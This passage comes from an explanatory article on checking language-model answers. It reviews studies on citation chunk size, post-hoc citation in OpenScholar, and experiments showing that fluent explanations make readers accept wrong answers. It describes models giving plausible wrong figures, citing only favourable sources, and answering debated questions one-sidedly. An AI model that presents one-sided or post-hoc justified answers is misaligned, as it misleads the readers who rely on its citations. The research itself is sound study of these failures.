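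One question is how much two methods for controlling robots improved success rates, and on how many real-world tasks. The papers report 28% over 12 tasks and 42.5% over four. Without access to the papers, one model answered about 25% over four tasks and 18% over six. That answer looks plausible, so a reader would have to check the papers to find the errors.

Liu and colleagues collected 4,978 questions, removing those that models could reliably answer from memory. Language models wrote the questions, and the researchers say the collection still needs human review. They have not yet tested systems that can search the papers.

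### Sentences or paragraphs?

A citation to a single sentence seems the easiest to check. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how requiring such narrow citations affects the citations models give. They gave four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, 585 questions and the full documents needed to answer them. They divided each document into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and the models had to cite chunks by number.

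Larger chunks mean more cited text, so Wang and colleagues compared only statements with similar numbers of cited sentences. The results for Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, were:

| Sentences cited | Citation F1 with the smallest chunks compared | Citation F1 with the best chunk size |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.51 (1 sentence) | 0.59 (2 sentences) |
| 4–7 | 0.51 (1 sentence) | 0.69 (4 sentences) |
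| 8–15 | 0.37 (1 sentence) | 0.67 (8 sentences) |
| 16–31 | 0.40 (2 sentences) | 0.68 (4 sentences) |

Across the four models, the best citation size was usually four to eight sentences, about a paragraph. Using the best size instead of the smallest improved citation F1 by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%, and hardly changed how often the answers were correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that single sentences break up evidence that belongs together. In their example, a model states a relationship and cites the sentence that names Alberic III, but the relationship appears only in the sentences that follow. SciFact's abstract about ibuprofen has the same problem, since the sentence on the drug's safety doesn't mention COVID-19.

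Part of the gain may come from how precision is measured. A cited chunk counts as precise if any of it is relevant, so an eight-sentence chunk with one relevant sentence gets a precision of 1, while citing the same eight sentences separately gets one eighth. Recall doesn't have this problem, because the judge reads all the cited text together.

The comparison also matches the amount of cited text but not the statements. A model citing eight-sentence chunks can't cite fewer than eight sentences, so even a simple statement falls in the 8–15 row. With single sentences, a statement falls there only if the model picked at least eight, which probably means it was harder to support. This problem is smaller in the last row, where the model had to pick several chunks at either size. F1 still rose there from 0.40 to 0.68, though with wide margins of error.

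The study measures how well models cite. A full paragraph can support a statement more fully, but it takes longer to read. A system could cite the paragraph and highlight its most important sentence, so readers would have the context without having to search for the evidence.

### A supporting source may not be the cause

All of these scores test whether a source supports a statement, not whether the source led the model to make it. In OpenScholar, for example, the model drafts an answer, then looks for claims that lack a citation and adds one from the passages it has retrieved. The added source may fully support the claim, even though the model wrote the claim before adding the citation and may have drawn it from its training.

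To find out whether a source influenced an answer, a researcher has to change or delete the source and ask the question again. For the statin trial, an auditor would swap the two percentages and check whether the answer changes.

A reader can check whether the 16% is correct without knowing where the model got it. How the model reached its answer matters more when judging the answer as a whole. A model can start from "yes" and then search for sources that support it, and every citation may still be accurate. For lopinavir/ritonavir, it could cite the favourable abstract and leave out the other one. Citation precision would be perfect, and a reader who checked every link would find nothing wrong.

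Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' results show that accurate citations don't prevent one-sided answers. GPT-5's deep research mode had the most accurate citations, but it presented only one side in 55% of its answers to debated questions. The other products in the table did so in 63% to 95% of theirs.

### An experiment with 308 readers

Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps people predict a model's answer. Catching an error is a different task, because the reader sees the answer and must judge whether it is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, with 308 American adults in August 2024.

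Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from an invented model called Theta. The response was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three web pages. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was wrong half the time, but they were not told this. They could open the links but not search the web themselves.

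Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. They asked ChatGPT to explain why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. When the answer was wrong, ChatGPT therefore had to justify a conclusion it had been given, much as e-SNLI's workers had to justify labels they hadn't chosen. The links came from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, and mostly led to accurate and relevant pages.

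| Theta's answer came with | Participants right when Theta was right | Participants right when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

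Each percentage is based on 308 answers, so a difference of less than about seven points could easily be due to chance. The fall from 21.8% to 17.2% is therefore weak evidence that an explanation alone makes errors harder to catch. There is stronger evidence for the ten-point benefit of sources alone, and for the finding that explanations help people when the model is right but not when it is wrong.

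Participants couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. Without sources, they rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. An explanation also made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% wanted to ask one after a bare answer, but only 28% did after an explanation.

How harmful this is depends on how often the model is wrong. If a model were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would be right 63% of the time with bare answers, 69% with sources, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. On average, explanations would improve their decisions, even though they would accept more of the model's mistakes. Accepting every answer would do better still, at 90%. Participants rejected many correct answers, probably because the questions were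 chosen to be counterintuitive, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to ordinary questions.

### Most people don't open the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Those who opened one spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08). When Theta was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% of the time if they had not.

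Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because those who clicked were more careful to begin with. People who opened at least one page still ended up with the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the pages generally contained the right information.

When Theta was wrong, people opened sources for 28% of the answers without an explanation and 22% of those with one. When Theta was right, the drop was smaller, from 28% to 25%, and only marginally significant (p = 0.086). Explanations may discourage people from opening sources, perhaps because a fluent paragraph looks like enough evidence. If they do, this would help explain why adding an explanation weakened the benefit of sources.

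In a smaller study before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if each square gets twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT's only error was the size of the board. Its calculation looked fine, and one participant accepted the answer until a source revealed the error.

### Explanations that expose the error

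Explanations helped when they contradicted the answer, which three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment happened to do. Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it was consistent.

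Kim and colleagues planned this analysis in advance, but they did not control which explanations contradicted themselves. The contradictions concern three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Still, the result fits the idea that the two population figures let a reader test the answer without any other knowledge, while a consistent explanation does not. Even so, 70% of responses accepted an answer that the text disproved.

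Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, planted errors of this kind on purpose. They gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking problems, each with step-by-step reasoning and a conclusion from GPT-5. In seven of them, the researchers changed the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could notice that one didn't follow from the other. Participants had to decide whether the response was correct. The table gives the estimated probability that they judged it correctly, with 95% confidence intervals:

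| Length of response | Response was wrong | Response was right |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Friedman and colleagues conclude that medium-length responses may help people find errors, but the evidence is weak. The seven wrong responses were split into three length groups, so each group had only two or three. Each problem appeared at only one length, so the problems in the middle group may have been easier. The intervals for wrong responses also overlap. Even the "long" responses had at most 150 words, far fewer than a deep research report.

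Participants did clearly worse on both short and long responses with planted errors than the 50% they would have scored by guessing. They tended to trust the response even though the evidence against it was on the screen.

### The cost of checking

A common account of these results is that an explanation helps people catch errors when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem without it. If checking takes as much effort, most people will accept the answer without checking the explanation or solving the problem themselves.

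Kim and colleagues' experiment fits this account fairly well. Participants could look things up only through the links, so an explanation without links was almost impossible to check unless it contradicted itself, in which case a reader needed only to compare two numbers. Links helped, and they made checking possible with about a minute of extra work.

For the question about statins and atrial fibrillation, the cost depends on what the answer contains:

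| What the answer offers | What a reader has to do to check it |
|---|---|
| "Statins seem to reduce atrial fibrillation" | find the study and read its results |
| An argument about how statins affect the heart | know enough cardiology to judge the argument |
| "16% compared with 33%", without a reference | search the article for the figures |
| The same figures with a link to the passage | read the passage and compare two numbers |

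Only the last of these is much cheaper than answering the question from the study itself, and it confirms only what the study found.

The effort of checking can't be the full explanation, because comparing 213 million with 430 million takes seconds and most participants still accepted the wrong answer. People also have to suspect that something is worth checking, and a confident explanation makes them less suspicious. This may be why people can do worse with an explanation than without one, which effort alone wouldn't explain.

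Experts can judge arguments that lay readers cannot, which makes some explanations easier for them to check. But experts' preferences are weak evidence of whether they catch errors. Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with answers written by other experts, and preferred the system's 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% when it used a much smaller model. They were comparing the quality of the answers, not looking for planted mistakes. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, also treats expert preference and the correctness of citations as separate measures.

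Checking a long report can take longer than doing the work yourself. The experts who wrote answers for ScholarQABench took an average of 56 minutes to find the papers and write each answer. At one minute per citation, a GPT-5 report with nearly 200 citations would take more than three hours to check, and few readers would check every link. The comparison is rough because the questions and answer lengths differ.

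A specialist can save time by checking only the statements that look surprising, but this works only when the errors are the statements that look surprising. It would have failed in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because they chose questions on which most people find the wrong answer more believable.
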